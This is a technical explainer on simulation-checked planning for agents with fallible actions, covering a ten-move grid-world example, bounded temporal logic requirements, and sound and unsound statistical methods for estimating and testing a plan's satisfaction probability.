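# Planning with fallible actions and safety requirements checked by simulation

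## The planning problem and the test of a single run

Simulation-checked planning is a way of choosing actions for a robot or other agent whose actions sometimes go wrong. The agent must meet a safety requirement over a fixed number of steps, such as hitting no more than two obstacles in ten moves. Because the outcome of each move is partly random, often no plan can guarantee the requirement, so the planner searches for one that will probably meet it. It runs candidate plans in a simulator, a program that imitates the agent and its surroundings, and counts how often each plan succeeds.

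The approach draws on automated planning to search for a sequence of actions, and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks systems against precisely stated requirements. One verification method, *statistical model checking*, simulates a system many times, checks each simulation against the requirement, and infers the probability of success from the number that pass. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, credit Younes and Simmons with pioneering it. The method is appealing because simulating a large system is usually easier than analysing every state the system could reach.

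### States, actions, plans and policies

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to determine what can happen next and with what probability. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do. Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, define a *Markov decision process* (MDP) as a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a finite set of actions A, and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

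A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions, a₁, a₂ and so on. The agent carries it out whatever happens, so engineers call it *open-loop*. A *policy* is a rule that chooses each action from the current state or the whole history, and is *closed-loop*. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), Volk, Heck and colleagues define a policy as a function from paths through the MDP to actions. By that definition, a plan is a policy whose choices depend only on the step number. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the agent acts and the requirement applies.

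The simulator in *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) takes a state and an action and returns the next state, which is always the same for the same input. A simulator for actions that can fail instead draws the next state at random, with the probabilities in P. It does not need a table of those probabilities, only a procedure that produces outcomes at the right rates. A *run* is one simulated execution of a plan or policy from the initial state to the horizon. The *satisfaction probability* of a plan or policy is the probability that a run of it meets the requirement.

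### The ten-move grid world

A small example from *Stacked Thompson Bandits* (Belzner and Gabor, 2017) contains all of these parts. An agent starts at position (0, 0) of a 10 × 10 grid and can move up, down, left or right. Obstacles are placed at random, with a ratio of obstacles to free positions of 0.2. Read literally, that ratio gives about 17 obstacles; if it means the share of all cells, it gives 20. The agent must carry out a plan of ten moves with fewer than three collisions. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible plans.

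Each move fails with probability p, and a failed move takes the agent in the opposite direction. Belzner and Gabor draw p uniformly between 0 and 1 for each world, so some agents almost always move as intended and others almost never do.

Belzner and Gabor give the four moves "obvious semantics" but do not define a collision or the edge of the grid. The worked example below therefore assumes that a move into an obstacle counts as one collision and leaves the agent where it was. A move off the grid also leaves the agent where it was, but does not count as a collision. Arya and colleagues use the same blocking rule in their own grid world, but they count only a meeting with a moving obstacle as a collision, and bumping into a fixed one has no penalty beyond the step itself.

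### The requirement as a formula

Belzner and Gabor write the requirement as

φ = □ₕ≤₁₀ (collisions ≤ 2)

The letter φ is the formula's name. The part in brackets is true of a state if at most two collisions have happened so far. The square □, which many papers write as G, means "always". Its subscript limits "always" to the steps h from 0 to 10, which cover the starting state and the state after each of the ten moves. The whole formula means that the running total of collisions never exceeds two from the start through the tenth move.

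This notation belongs to temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about how things unfold over time. The common version, linear temporal logic, classically describes infinite sequences of states, and a simulation always ends. One remedy, which *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) adopts, is to interpret the same formulas on finite sequences, with "always" meaning "at every remaining step". Another is *bounded* linear temporal logic, which attaches a limit to each temporal operator. Its grammar, as set out in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017), is short: the constants true and false, basic statements about a state, "and", "not", and a bounded "until". The bound can be an amount of time or a number of states. "Eventually ψ" is then shorthand for "true until ψ", and "always ψ" for "not eventually not ψ". The grid requirement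 unpacks to

φ = not (true until, within ten steps, collisions ≥ 3)

In other words, the third collision does not happen within ten steps. A program can determine in finitely many steps whether a given sequence of states satisfies a bounded formula, as *Dynamic Verification of SystemC with Statistical Model Checking* (2014) points out, so such formulas can serve as tests on simulations.

The formula φ is true or false of a single run and contains no probability. Probability appears in statements about the plan. Zuliani and colleagues write P≥θ(φ) for the claim that φ holds with probability at least θ. *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (Belzner and Gabor, 2017), a companion paper that uses the same grid, sets θ to 0.9, so a plan is acceptable if it hits fewer than three obstacles in at least 90% of executions. The planner in *Stacked Thompson Bandits* has no such threshold and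 searches for a plan with a high probability of satisfying φ.

### Checking one run

The test of one run takes a starting state, a plan and the requirement, and returns true or false. It sets the collision counter to zero and then repeats the same routine for each action in the plan:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below p, the move fails, and the opposite direction replaces the chosen one.
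2. Find the neighbouring cell in the resulting direction. If it is free, move the agent there. If it holds an obstacle, leave the agent in place and add one to the counter. If it lies off the grid, leave the agent in place.
3. If the counter has reached three, return false and stop.

If all ten actions pass without a third collision, the test returns true.

In this example, the map has obstacles at (2, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 2), where the first coordinate increases to the right and the second increases upwards. Any other obstacles are assumed to be too far away to matter. The plan is right, up, up, right, right, up, right, up, right, up. If every move works, the agent reaches (5, 5) without hitting an obstacle. The table shows a run in which only the second move fails.

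| Move | Chosen | Actual | Result | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | moves to (1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | up | down (failure) | edge of grid, stays at (1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | up | up | moves to (1, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | right | right | obstacle at (2, 1), stays at (1, 1) | 1 |
| 5 | right | right | obstacle at (2, 1), stays at (1, 1) | 2 |
| 6 | up | up | moves to (1, 2) | 2 |
| 7 | right | right | moves to (2, 2) | 2 |
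| 8 | up | up | obstacle at (2, 3), stays at (2, 2) | 3: return false |

The failure itself was harmless, but it left the agent one row lower than planned. The plan was open-loop, so the agent kept making moves chosen for a different position. At p = 0.1, a run begins in exactly this way with probability 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.048.

The test result also depends on the assumed collision rule. If the agent could enter an obstacle's cell, with each entry counted as one collision, the same draws would take it through (2, 1) on the fourth move and (4, 2) on the seventh. It would finish at (5, 4) with two collisions, and the test would return true. Anyone who wants to reproduce a published satisfaction probability therefore needs both the map and the collision rule.

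The state has to include the collision counter. Suppose two runs have both reached (2, 2) after seven moves, one with no collisions and the other with two. Another collision would make the second run fail but leave the first within its limit. If the state were only the agent's cell, both runs would be in the same state but have different futures, violating the Markov property. The statement "collisions ≤ 2" would also be neither true nor false of a state, since a cell doesn't record past collisions. With the counter, the example needs at most 301 states: 100 cells combined with a count of 0, 1 or 2, plus a single state for all failed runs.

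Other researchers use the same device under other names. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, test a simulated car against a rule that forbids more than one near-stop in a drive. They add a *monitor*, a small machine that tracks events in the simulation and records whatever part of the history the rule depends on. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state instead of the amount already used. In the grid world that would be two minus the number of collisions, with a violation when the budget drops below zero. A policy can learn to move more cautiously as the budget shrinks, but a plan cannot respond to it, so while the agent carries out a plan, the counter affects only the verdict.

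A run can stop at the third collision because the counter never goes down, so no later move can restore the requirement. Pomalapally and colleagues call this kind of requirement a *safety specification*, meaning that a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to establish a violation. Checking the final total is also enough to establish "always" here, because a total of two or less after ten moves implies two or less at every earlier point. A requirement on something that can recover, such as a battery's charge, would have to be checked at every step. In the grid world, a run can sometimes stop early with a success too. If eight moves have passed without a collision, the last two cannot produce three, so the test can return true at once.

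### What a failed action does

Reversal is one of several ways to model a failed action. In the grid world of Arya and colleagues, the agent moves in the intended direction 70 percent of the time and slips to the left or right of it with a chance of 15 percent each. *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* introduces its problem with an agent whose failed moves have no effect, though its experiment reverses them, as in the sister paper. The choice of model determines which obstacles a failed move can hit. When the agent tries to move up, these are the obstacles below it under the reversal model and those to its left and right under the slip model. If failed moves have no effect, a failure cannot cause a collision directly, but it can leave the agent in a different position from the one its plan assumes.

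Being out of step can be worse. Suppose the third move of the plan fails instead of the second on the map above. The agent is then at (1, 1) and trying to go up.

| Effect of the failed third move | Position afterwards | Outcome of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed (down) | (1, 0) | One collision: true |
| Slip to the left | (0, 1) | Two collisions: true |
| Slip to the right | stays at (1, 1), one collision | Third collision at move 5: false |
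| No effect | stays at (1, 1) | Third collision at move 8: false |

The reversal looks like the most drastic failure, but on this map it takes the agent along a nearly clear row, while standing still leads to a violation. The failures would rank differently on another map, so a satisfaction probability computed under one failure model does not indicate the probability under another.

Reversal also has a symmetry that the other two models lack. If ā is the opposite of action a, then choosing a at failure rate p moves the agent in direction a with probability 1 − p and in direction ā with probability p. Choosing ā at failure rate 1 − p gives the same probabilities. A plan at failure rate p therefore has the same satisfaction probability as the plan with every action reversed at failure rate 1 − p. An agent whose moves fail nine times in ten is as easy to control as one whose moves fail once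 in ten, provided that the planner reverses every action, and at p = 1 the outcome of every move is certain. (If failed moves had no effect, an agent with p = 1 would never leave its starting cell, and every plan would meet the requirement.) Belzner and Gabor draw p from the whole range between 0 and 1, but p affects the difficulty of their worlds only through its distance from one half.

The hardest case is p = 1/2. "Up" and "down" then both mean a step up or down with equal chance, and "left" and "right" coincide in the same way. Each step offers two distinct choices, vertical or horizontal, so at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the million or so plans differ in effect. The best of them cannot be better than the best plan at any other failure rate, because a planner facing a low failure rate can imitate a higher one, up to one half, by reversing some of its actions at random. At p = 0.1, for instance,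 reversing each action with probability 0.25 gives an effective failure rate of 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3. Reversing actions at random amounts to choosing a plan at random, which on average cannot do better than using the best of those plans.

All of this takes p as known and each failure as independent of the others, conditions that a real machine may not meet.

### From collision rates to a satisfaction probability

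The satisfaction probability of a particular plan depends on the map, and usually has to come from many runs. A simplified case gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that every step brings a collision with the same probability q, whatever the agent's position and whatever happened before. The number of collisions in ten steps then follows the binomial distribution, and the requirement holds with probability

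(1 − q)¹⁰ + 10q(1 − q)⁹ + 45q²(1 − q)⁸

The terms are the probabilities of no collision, exactly one and exactly two. The factors 10 and 45 count the ways to choose the steps at which one or two collisions occur. For q = 0.1 the terms are 0.349, 0.387 and 0.194, which add up to about 0.93. For q = 0.2 the total is about 0.68. Doubling the collision rate therefore raises the chance of a violation from 7 percent to 32 percent. The companion paper's threshold of 0.9 is met only if q is at most about 0.116.

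The horizon matters as much as the rate. If q is 0.1 but there are twenty steps instead of ten, the probability of at most two collisions is again 0.68. Pomalapally and colleagues report a similar pattern in their simulated car, which broke the near-stop rule more often on longer routes. The car kept the rule in 66.5 percent of 1,000 runs on a straight road followed by an intersection, and in 35.5 percent on a route of five segments. The routes also differ in the kinds of segments they contain, so length may not be the whole explanation.

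Collisions in the grid world are not independent. In the run traced above, a single failure led to three collisions, two of them with the same obstacle. This clustering changes how the average number of collisions relates to how often a run has too many, so a probability requirement differs from a limit on the average.

Limits on the average are common in safe reinforcement learning, where agents learn a policy from rewards while respecting safety constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one of the most popular versions. Each state and action carries a cost between 0 and 1, and the expected total cost, with later costs usually weighted less, must stay below a threshold. This version is popular partly because the expected total cost has the same mathematical form as the expected reward that the agent already maximises. *Safe and Robust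 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separately lists constraints that limit the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. The grid requirement, together with a minimum probability of satisfying it, is a constraint of this second kind.

The average number of collisions and the satisfaction probability can rank plans in opposite orders. Suppose a run satisfies the requirement if it has at most two collisions. A plan that results in exactly two collisions in every run has an average of 2 and a satisfaction probability of 1. Another plan results in no collisions in 70 percent of runs and three in the other 30 percent, so its average is 0.9 and its satisfaction probability is 0.7. A limit of one collision on average admits only the second plan, while a required satisfaction probability of 0.9 admits only the first.

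A strict enough limit on the average number of collisions does imply a probability requirement. Every violating run contains at least three collisions, so the chance of a violation is at most a third of the average, and an average of 0.3 or less guarantees a satisfaction probability of at least 0.9. But in the independent case, plans with an average as high as 1.16 also reach 0.9, and a limit of 0.3 would exclude most of them.

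*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more refined version of this argument, which aims to keep the probability of ever entering an unsafe state below some δ. Over a sequence of T + 1 states, each unsafe state adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) to a total and each safe state adds −δ/(T + 1), so the total equals the number of unsafe states minus δ. If the average total is zero or less, the average number of unsafe states is at most δ, and the probability of entering even one cannot be greater than that average. However, a plan can keep this probability below δ and still violate the constraint on the average. In the grid world, let the unsafe states be those with three or more collisions, and let δ be 0.1. Suppose a plan reaches its third collision at the eighth move in 5 percent of runs and never reaches it in the rest. Its satisfaction probability is 0.95, above the required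 0.9. But each run that reaches a third collision contains three unsafe states, after the eighth, ninth and tenth moves. The average number of unsafe states is therefore 0.15, which is greater than δ, so the constraint on the average rejects the plan.

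## Estimating a plan's probability from repeated runs

The test of one run returns true or false. The same plan can pass one run and fail the next because actions fail at random, which is the only difference between runs. If the simulator draws fresh random numbers each time, the runs are *Bernoulli trials*, meaning independent trials with the same chance of success, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. That chance is the plan's satisfaction probability, written μ here because p is already the failure rate of a move.

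Score a success as 1 and a violation as 0. The average score is then μ, and the variance of one score (its average squared distance from μ) is μ(1 − μ)² + (1 − μ)μ², which simplifies to μ(1 − μ). If s of n runs succeed, the natural estimate of μ is s/n. Its average over many repetitions of the experiment is exactly μ. Because the variances of independent runs add up, its typical distance from μ is

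standard error = √(μ(1 − μ)/n)

At μ = 0.93, roughly the value in the earlier example with a collision rate of 0.1, the standard error is 0.026 after 100 runs and 0.008 after 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so simulating a city takes no more runs than simulating a 10 × 10 grid, although each run may take far longer.

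### Confidence, margin and coverage

An estimate can be farther from μ than the typical distance, so statistical model checkers report an interval around it. The *margin* ε is half the width of the interval. The *confidence level*, often 95 percent, is the minimum share of intervals that should contain μ if an engineer repeated the whole experiment many times with new runs. The permitted share of intervals that miss μ is α, here 0.05.

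A procedure's *coverage* is the share of its intervals that contain μ, and it can vary with μ. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a procedure sound if its coverage reaches the stated confidence for every possible μ. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that several popular formulas reach it only on average over all values of μ between 0 and 1. The average hides poor coverage at some values. This matters for planning because planners look for plans with μ close to 1, where the simplest formula has poor coverage.

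The confidence interval's coverage also depends on the planner having chosen the plan before making the runs, because the best of many estimates is biased upwards.

### Two sound intervals

In 1959 the statistician Masashi Okamoto proved that the chance of an estimate exceeding μ by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). The same limit applies to an estimate that is too low, so the chance of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to α and solving for n gives

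n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

Many authors call this the Hoeffding bound, after a more general inequality from 1963. For a margin of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, it requires 18,445 runs, whatever the value of μ.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, needs fewer runs. It uses the binomial distribution directly, together with the observed number of successes, s. The lower end of the interval is the value of μ at which s or more successes would have probability α/2, and the upper end is the value at which s or fewer would have that probability. (With no successes the lower end is 0, and with no violations the upper end is 1.) The interval can miss the true μ only if the count is improbably high or low for that μ. Each of these has probability at most α/2, so the interval contains μ with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the value of μ.

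Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that this interval is widest when exactly half the runs succeed, so users can calculate in advance the most runs they could need. For a margin of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, the maximum is 9,701 runs, a little over half of Okamoto's figure. If a plan succeeds in 93 percent of those runs, the margin is about 0.005. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson and advise against using Okamoto's bound to estimate probabilities because it is too cautious. In their example with 50 runs and a stated confidence of 90 percent, the coverage of Okamoto's bound was above 98 percent throughout.

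### Why the textbook interval misses too often

The interval in most introductory textbooks treats the estimate as normally distributed and puts s/n in place of μ in the standard error. At 95 percent confidence, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. A margin of 0.01 then takes at most 9,604 runs, only 97 fewer than Clopper–Pearson, but this interval does not keep the guarantee, as the right-hand column of this table shows.

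| Method, at 95% confidence | 93 of 100 runs succeed | 50 of 50 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (textbook) | 0.880 to 0.980 | 1 to 1 |
| Okamoto | 0.794 to 1 | 0.808 to 1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.861 to 0.971 | 0.929 to 1 |

When every run succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero and the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 1. Suppose that a plan has μ = 0.99. The probability that its first 50 runs all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, and the interval then excludes the true value. A normal interval with a stated confidence of 95 percent therefore contains the true value less than 40 percent of the time.

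Corrections help, but a corrected formula can still be unsound. In their survey, Meggendorfer and colleagues listed the Wilson interval with continuity correction among the sound methods. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of them, moved it to the unsound methods because its coverage can fall slightly below the stated confidence level when that level is high and μ is close to 0 or 1.

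Budde and colleagues also examined the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers. Eight let the user fix the number of runs, and five of those used a sound method for probabilities: three used Okamoto's bound and two used Clopper–Pearson. Ten let the user fix the margin instead and have the tool determine the number of runs. Only two of those ten used a sound method, Okamoto's bound in both cases. Users of some of these tools could have chosen a better method than the default. Budde and colleagues changed their own tool, modes, which now computes the number of runs in advance from the Clopper–Pearson worst case.

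### Checking after every run

Most of the unsound tools in the fixed-margin group recompute an interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. This saves runs when μ is near 0 or 1, but it breaks the guarantee even if the underlying interval is Clopper–Pearson, because the interval's width depends on the estimate. A lucky streak of successes pushes the estimate towards 1, which narrows the interval and ends the experiment while the estimate is still too high. Budde and colleagues measured the effect for average rewards, a related quantity that need not lie between 0 and 1. On 44 benchmark problems, stopping when the normal interval was narrow enough gave coverage as low as 72 percent instead of the stated 95 percent.

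In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) analyse the more general habit of adding a batch of runs whenever a result looks too vague. A 95 percent interval has a 5 percent chance of missing μ when computed at 100 runs and another 5 percent chance when recomputed at 200, so the chance of at least one miss can be greater than 5 percent. They prove that, for the usual intervals and some values of μ, continuing to add runs and recompute will eventually produce an interval that misses μ, with probability one. Six of the seven earlier methods they reviewed for estimating the transition probabilities of an MDP made this mistake, which invalidates those six methods' correctness proofs.

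One of several sound ways to save runs is to work in two steps. An engineer could first allot half of the permitted error, 0.025, to a rough interval for μ from a few hundred runs. If the lower end of that interval is at least 0.9, the second step needs only about 4,600 new runs for a margin of 0.01, instead of 9,701.

Another option is to fix a list of checkpoints and divide the permitted error α among them, for instance α/2 for the first, α/4 for the second and so on, adding up to α. Kueffner and colleagues show that the way the error is divided affects whether the margin can shrink to zero. If the checkpoints are 100 runs apart and the share halves each time, the Okamoto margin never falls below 0.059, however many runs are made, because the stricter confidence required at each checkpoint offsets the gain from the extra runs. The margin does go to zero if the shares shrink more slowly,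 in proportion to 1/i² at the i-th checkpoint.

A *confidence sequence* removes the need for checkpoints. It gives an interval after every run, with a 95 percent chance that all the intervals contain μ at once. The user can look at the results at any time and stop for any reason, but the interval at any given number of runs is slightly wider.

### Testing against a threshold

Often a planner only has to determine whether μ reaches a threshold θ, such as 0.9. It can use a sound interval to do this, accepting the plan if the whole interval lies above θ and rejecting it if the whole interval lies below θ. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. This happens with 93 successes in 100 runs, because the Clopper–Pearson interval contains 0.9. Tests designed for thresholds usually need fewer runs than this method.

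*Verification and Planning for Stochastic Processes with Asynchronous Events* (Younes, 2005) treats the question like factory quality control, where an inspector examines items until it is clear whether the process makes enough good ones. No practical number of runs can separate a plan with μ = 0.9 from one with μ = 0.8999, so the user sets an *indifference region* around θ, from a lower value μ₁ to an upper value μ₀, within which either verdict is acceptable. The probability of rejecting a plan with μ ≥ μ₀ must be at most α, and the probability of accepting a plan with μ ≤ μ₁ must be at most β.

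The number of runs needed depends mostly on the width of this region. In a test whose number of runs is fixed in advance, halving the width requires about four times as many runs, while reducing the error probabilities increases the number only logarithmically. The number also depends on where the region lies. With both error probabilities at 0.01, Younes calculates 54,117 runs for the region from 0.495 to 0.505, but 19,481 for an equally wide one from 0.895 to 0.905.

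The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, decides after each run whether to continue. It compares how well two candidate values, μ₁ and μ₀, explain the results so far. For θ = 0.9, take μ₁ = 0.85, μ₀ = 0.95 and α = β = 0.05. The test then works as follows:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. Make a run. After a success, multiply the ratio by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. After a violation, multiply it by 0.15/0.05, which is 3.
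3. If the ratio is at most β/(1 − α) = 1/19, accept the plan. If it is at least (1 − β)/α = 19, reject the plan. Otherwise return to step 2.

A plan that succeeds every time passes after 27 runs. The test rejects a plan whose first three runs are all violations, because they bring the ratio to 27. One violation offsets almost ten successes, so a plan with a single early violation needs 37 successes to pass.

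The results can be checked after every run because this test's limits account for all the checks together. If μ is 0.95, the average factor per run is 0.95 × (0.85/0.95) + 0.05 × 3 = 1, so the average ratio stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and behaves this way has a chance of at most 1/19 of ever reaching 19. The test therefore wrongly rejects the plan at most 5.3 percent of the time. This is slightly above the 5 percent target because Wald's limits are approximate, but he showed that the two error probabilities cannot both exceed their targets. Kueffner and colleagues build some of their confidence sequences on the same inequality.

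According to Wald's formulas, his test needs an average of about 52 runs for a plan with μ = 0.95 and 38 for one with μ = 0.85, while a fixed-size test with the same guarantees needs about 90. The difference is smallest for plans inside the indifference region, where Wald's test averages about 71 runs near μ = 0.91. There is also no upper limit on how many runs any one test may take. When the error probabilities are very small, Wald's test can need more runs on average than the fixed-size test. For an indifference region from 0.3 to 0.5 and error probabilities of 0.0001, Younes reports 326 runs for the fixed-size test and an average of 510 for Wald's test at the least favourable μ.

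### The Beta posterior

Belzner and Gabor use a Bayesian rule in *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty*. Bayesian methods give the unknown μ a probability distribution. The *prior* describes beliefs about μ before any runs, and the *posterior* describes them afterwards. Their prior is uniform, so every value of μ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After s successes and f violations, the plausibility of each value is proportional to its prior plausibility times the probability of those results, μˢ(1 − μ)ᶠ. The posterior is a *Beta distribution*, Beta(s + 1, f + 1). Each new run updates it by adding one to s or f. Its average is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is 0.922 for 93 successes in 100 runs.

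Their algorithm also draws the failure rate of a move from a distribution before each run, which is unnecessary when the rate is known. After each run it calculates c, the posterior probability that μ is above the threshold of 0.9. It accepts the plan once c is at least 0.95 and rejects it once c is at most 0.05. After s successes and no violations, c equals 1 − 0.9^(s+1). The table gives c for some short histories.

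| Results so far | c | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | continue |
| Violation | 0.010 | reject |
| Success | 0.190 | continue |
| Success, violation | 0.028 | reject |
| Success, success, violation | 0.052 | continue |
| 27 successes | 0.948 | continue |
| 28 successes | 0.953 | accept |

The uniform prior gives a probability of only 0.1 to values above 0.9, so the test starts much closer to rejecting a plan than to accepting it. A violation in either of the first two runs is enough to reject the plan, while accepting it takes 28 straight successes.

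A good plan with μ = 0.95 has a violation in its first two runs with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the rule wrongly rejects it at least 9.75 percent of the time. A second violation by the seventh run also leads to rejection, which brings the total to about 11.8 percent, and later rejections can add to that. Wald's test above wrongly rejects the same plan at most 5.3 percent of the time. The rule can also wrongly accept a bad plan more than 5 percent of the time. A plan with μ just below 0.9 has about a 5.2 percent chance of passing its first 28 runs, and the rule can also accept it later.

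Yet Belzner and Gabor describe the error bound as 5 percent, and in their experiment it held. This is possible because the bound is an average over the prior. In a large population of plans whose values of μ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of all first runs end in a violation. Plans with μ above 0.9 make up a tenth of the population and violate the requirement in 5 percent of their runs on average, so they account for 0.5 percent of all first runs. Only 1 in 100 of the plans rejected after one run therefore has μ above 0.9 and is rejected by mistake, which is the value of c in the table. The same reasoning applies at every stopping point, so at most 5 percent of all rejections in this population are mistakes. The bound is not a guarantee for any particular μ. If every plan has μ = 0.95, the rule still rejects more than a tenth of them, and all of those rejections are mistakes.

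Belzner and Gabor tested their rule on random plans in randomly generated worlds, and counted errors across all the plans together. A planner that has already searched for good plans produces a different mix, for which a uniform prior is too pessimistic. Belzner and Gabor suggest that the bound may depend closely on the choice of prior, though they mean the prior for the failure rate. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for an arbitrary system, although they accept the method where a prior is known.

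### Rare violations

A limit of one violation in ten executions is lenient for a machine that can hurt someone. Suppose the violation rate, 1 − μ, must be below 0.001. A plan with a rate of exactly 0.001 completes n runs without a violation with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 at n = 2,995. Therefore, 2,995 runs without a violation support a rate below 0.001 at 95 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean runs needed at this confidence level is about three divided by the rate. Younes gives a more extreme case, in which an engineer needs 2,302,574 runs without a failure to limit the chance of accepting a system that fails once in 100,000 runs to 10⁻¹⁰.

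A test that allows no violations often rejects good plans. A plan with a violation rate of 0.0005, half the limit, completes 2,995 runs without a violation only 22 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, a plan needs a rate of about 0.000017. A test that allows one violation passes good plans more often but takes about 4,740 runs, and the engineer has to choose it beforehand. Extending the test only after a violation has appeared is another case of checking until the result looks right.

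Measuring a small violation rate takes more runs than bounding it. If the rate is v, the relative standard error after n runs is about 1/√(vn). Reducing that error to 10 percent therefore takes about 100/v runs, or 100,000 when v is 0.001, and almost all of these runs add little information because they contain no violation.

*Importance sampling* makes the interesting runs more common and then corrects for the distortion. Suppose that a plan in the grid world violates its requirement exactly when three or more of its ten moves fail, and that the true failure rate p is 0.01. The violation rate is then 0.000114, and direct simulation needs about 880,000 runs for a relative error of 10 percent. The engineer can instead run the simulator with a higher failure rate p′. If j moves fail in a run, its weight is

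(p/p′)ʲ × ((1 − p)/(1 − p′))¹⁰⁻ʲ

A run's weight is the probability of its pattern of failures in the real system divided by the probability of that pattern in the altered one. The estimate is the total weight of the violating runs divided by the number of all runs. On average it equals the true violation rate, because the weight cancels the change in how often each pattern occurs. With p′ = 0.3, about 260 runs give the same accuracy as 880,000 runs without the alteration.

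A poorly chosen p′ can take far more runs than direct simulation. At p′ = 0.9, almost every run is a violation, but most violations contain eight or more failures and have negligible weights. The estimate then depends on a few runs with exactly three failures and very large weights, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 11 million runs. Real requirements also depend on which moves fail, which makes a good alteration harder to find than in this example. The Clopper–Pearson interval no longer applies, because the results are weights instead of zeros and ones.

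### Reusing runs across scenarios

Weighting also makes it possible to reuse runs from one situation in another. Pomalapally and colleagues, whose simulated car appeared earlier, used it to avoid simulating every new route from scratch. They built their routes from straight roads, intersections, roundabouts and curves. They simulated each kind of segment separately, stored the runs and combined the results.

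Results from separate segments can be combined because the monitor records everything about the past that the requirement depends on. For each state in which the monitor can enter a segment, the stored runs show how often it leaves in each possible state. Chaining these frequencies from segment to segment gives an estimate of the probability that the requirement holds at the end of the route. In the grid world, this would mean simulating the first and second halves of a plan separately and carrying the collision count from the first half into the second.

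The car's own state also has to match. A car may enter the intersection faster, or at a different angle, than the cars in the stored intersection runs did. Pomalapally and colleagues therefore weight each stored run by the frequency of its starting state among cars leaving the previous segment, divided by its frequency in the stored set. They estimate both frequencies with *kernel density estimation*, which replaces each recorded state with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps. The weights work only if the two sets of states overlap, and the density estimates become unreliable when a state has many dimensions.

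The tests covered all 28 combinations of seven routes and four requirements. With 1,000 runs per segment, most estimates were close to those from 1,000 runs of the whole route. For a rule against driving very slowly for more than three consecutive steps, on a straight road followed by an intersection, combining the segment results gave 0.707 and running the whole route gave 0.675. The largest gap was 0.116, for a requirement on sustained steering along a route with its segments in random order. The paper attributes this gap to a mismatch between the states in which one segment ended and those in which the next began.

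In a second experiment, each method had 15 minutes of simulation time. The segment method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average, because segments are shorter than routes and ran in parallel. Its estimates differed by 0.029 on average from its own earlier 1,000-run results, while the direct estimates differed by 0.039 from theirs. These differences measure how quickly each method's estimates converge, not how accurate they are. The published numbers give both methods an average difference of 0.039 from the direct 1,000-run results. When both methods had the same total computing time, the differences from their own 1,000-run results were 0.038 and 0.039.

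The segment method did much better where whole routes were slow to simulate. On one route with segments in random order, only 20 direct runs finished in 15 minutes. For a requirement that the car speed up, slow down and speed up again, the direct estimate was off by 0.275 after 15 minutes and by 0.188 after an hour, while the segment method was off by 0.014 after 15 minutes. Its main benefit is that it can reuse stored runs for many routes, while direct simulation has to start again for each one. Storing more runs reduces the random error in a combined estimate, but it does not remove error caused by poorly matched segments.

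## The cost of checking every plan

The most direct planner would estimate the satisfaction probability of every possible plan and keep the best. A horizon of H steps gives 4ᴴ plans, which is about a million at ten steps and 1.1 trillion at twenty. Belzner and Gabor use 1,000 simulation runs to measure how good a plan really is. At that rate, checking every plan would take about 1.05 billion runs for the ten-step grid world and 1.1 quadrillion for a twenty-step version.

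### A million estimates at once

With 738 runs per plan, Okamoto's bound says the chance that one plan's estimate is off by 0.05 or more is at most 5 percent. Across a million plans, some errors that large are almost certain. For example, if every plan succeeded half the time, about 7,500 of the estimates would be off by at least 0.05.

The *union bound* gives a way to make all the estimates right at once. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. If there are N plans and the total permitted error is α, the engineer can therefore allow each plan an error of α/N. Putting α/N in place of α in the formula for one plan gives

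n ≥ ln(2N/α) / (2ε²) = (ln(2/α) + H ln 4) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 and a total error of 0.05, this comes to 3,511 runs for each of the 4¹⁰ plans. That is less than five times the number needed if there were only one plan, although about a million estimates must now all be within the margin. Each further step in the horizon adds only about 277 runs per plan but multiplies the number of plans by four.

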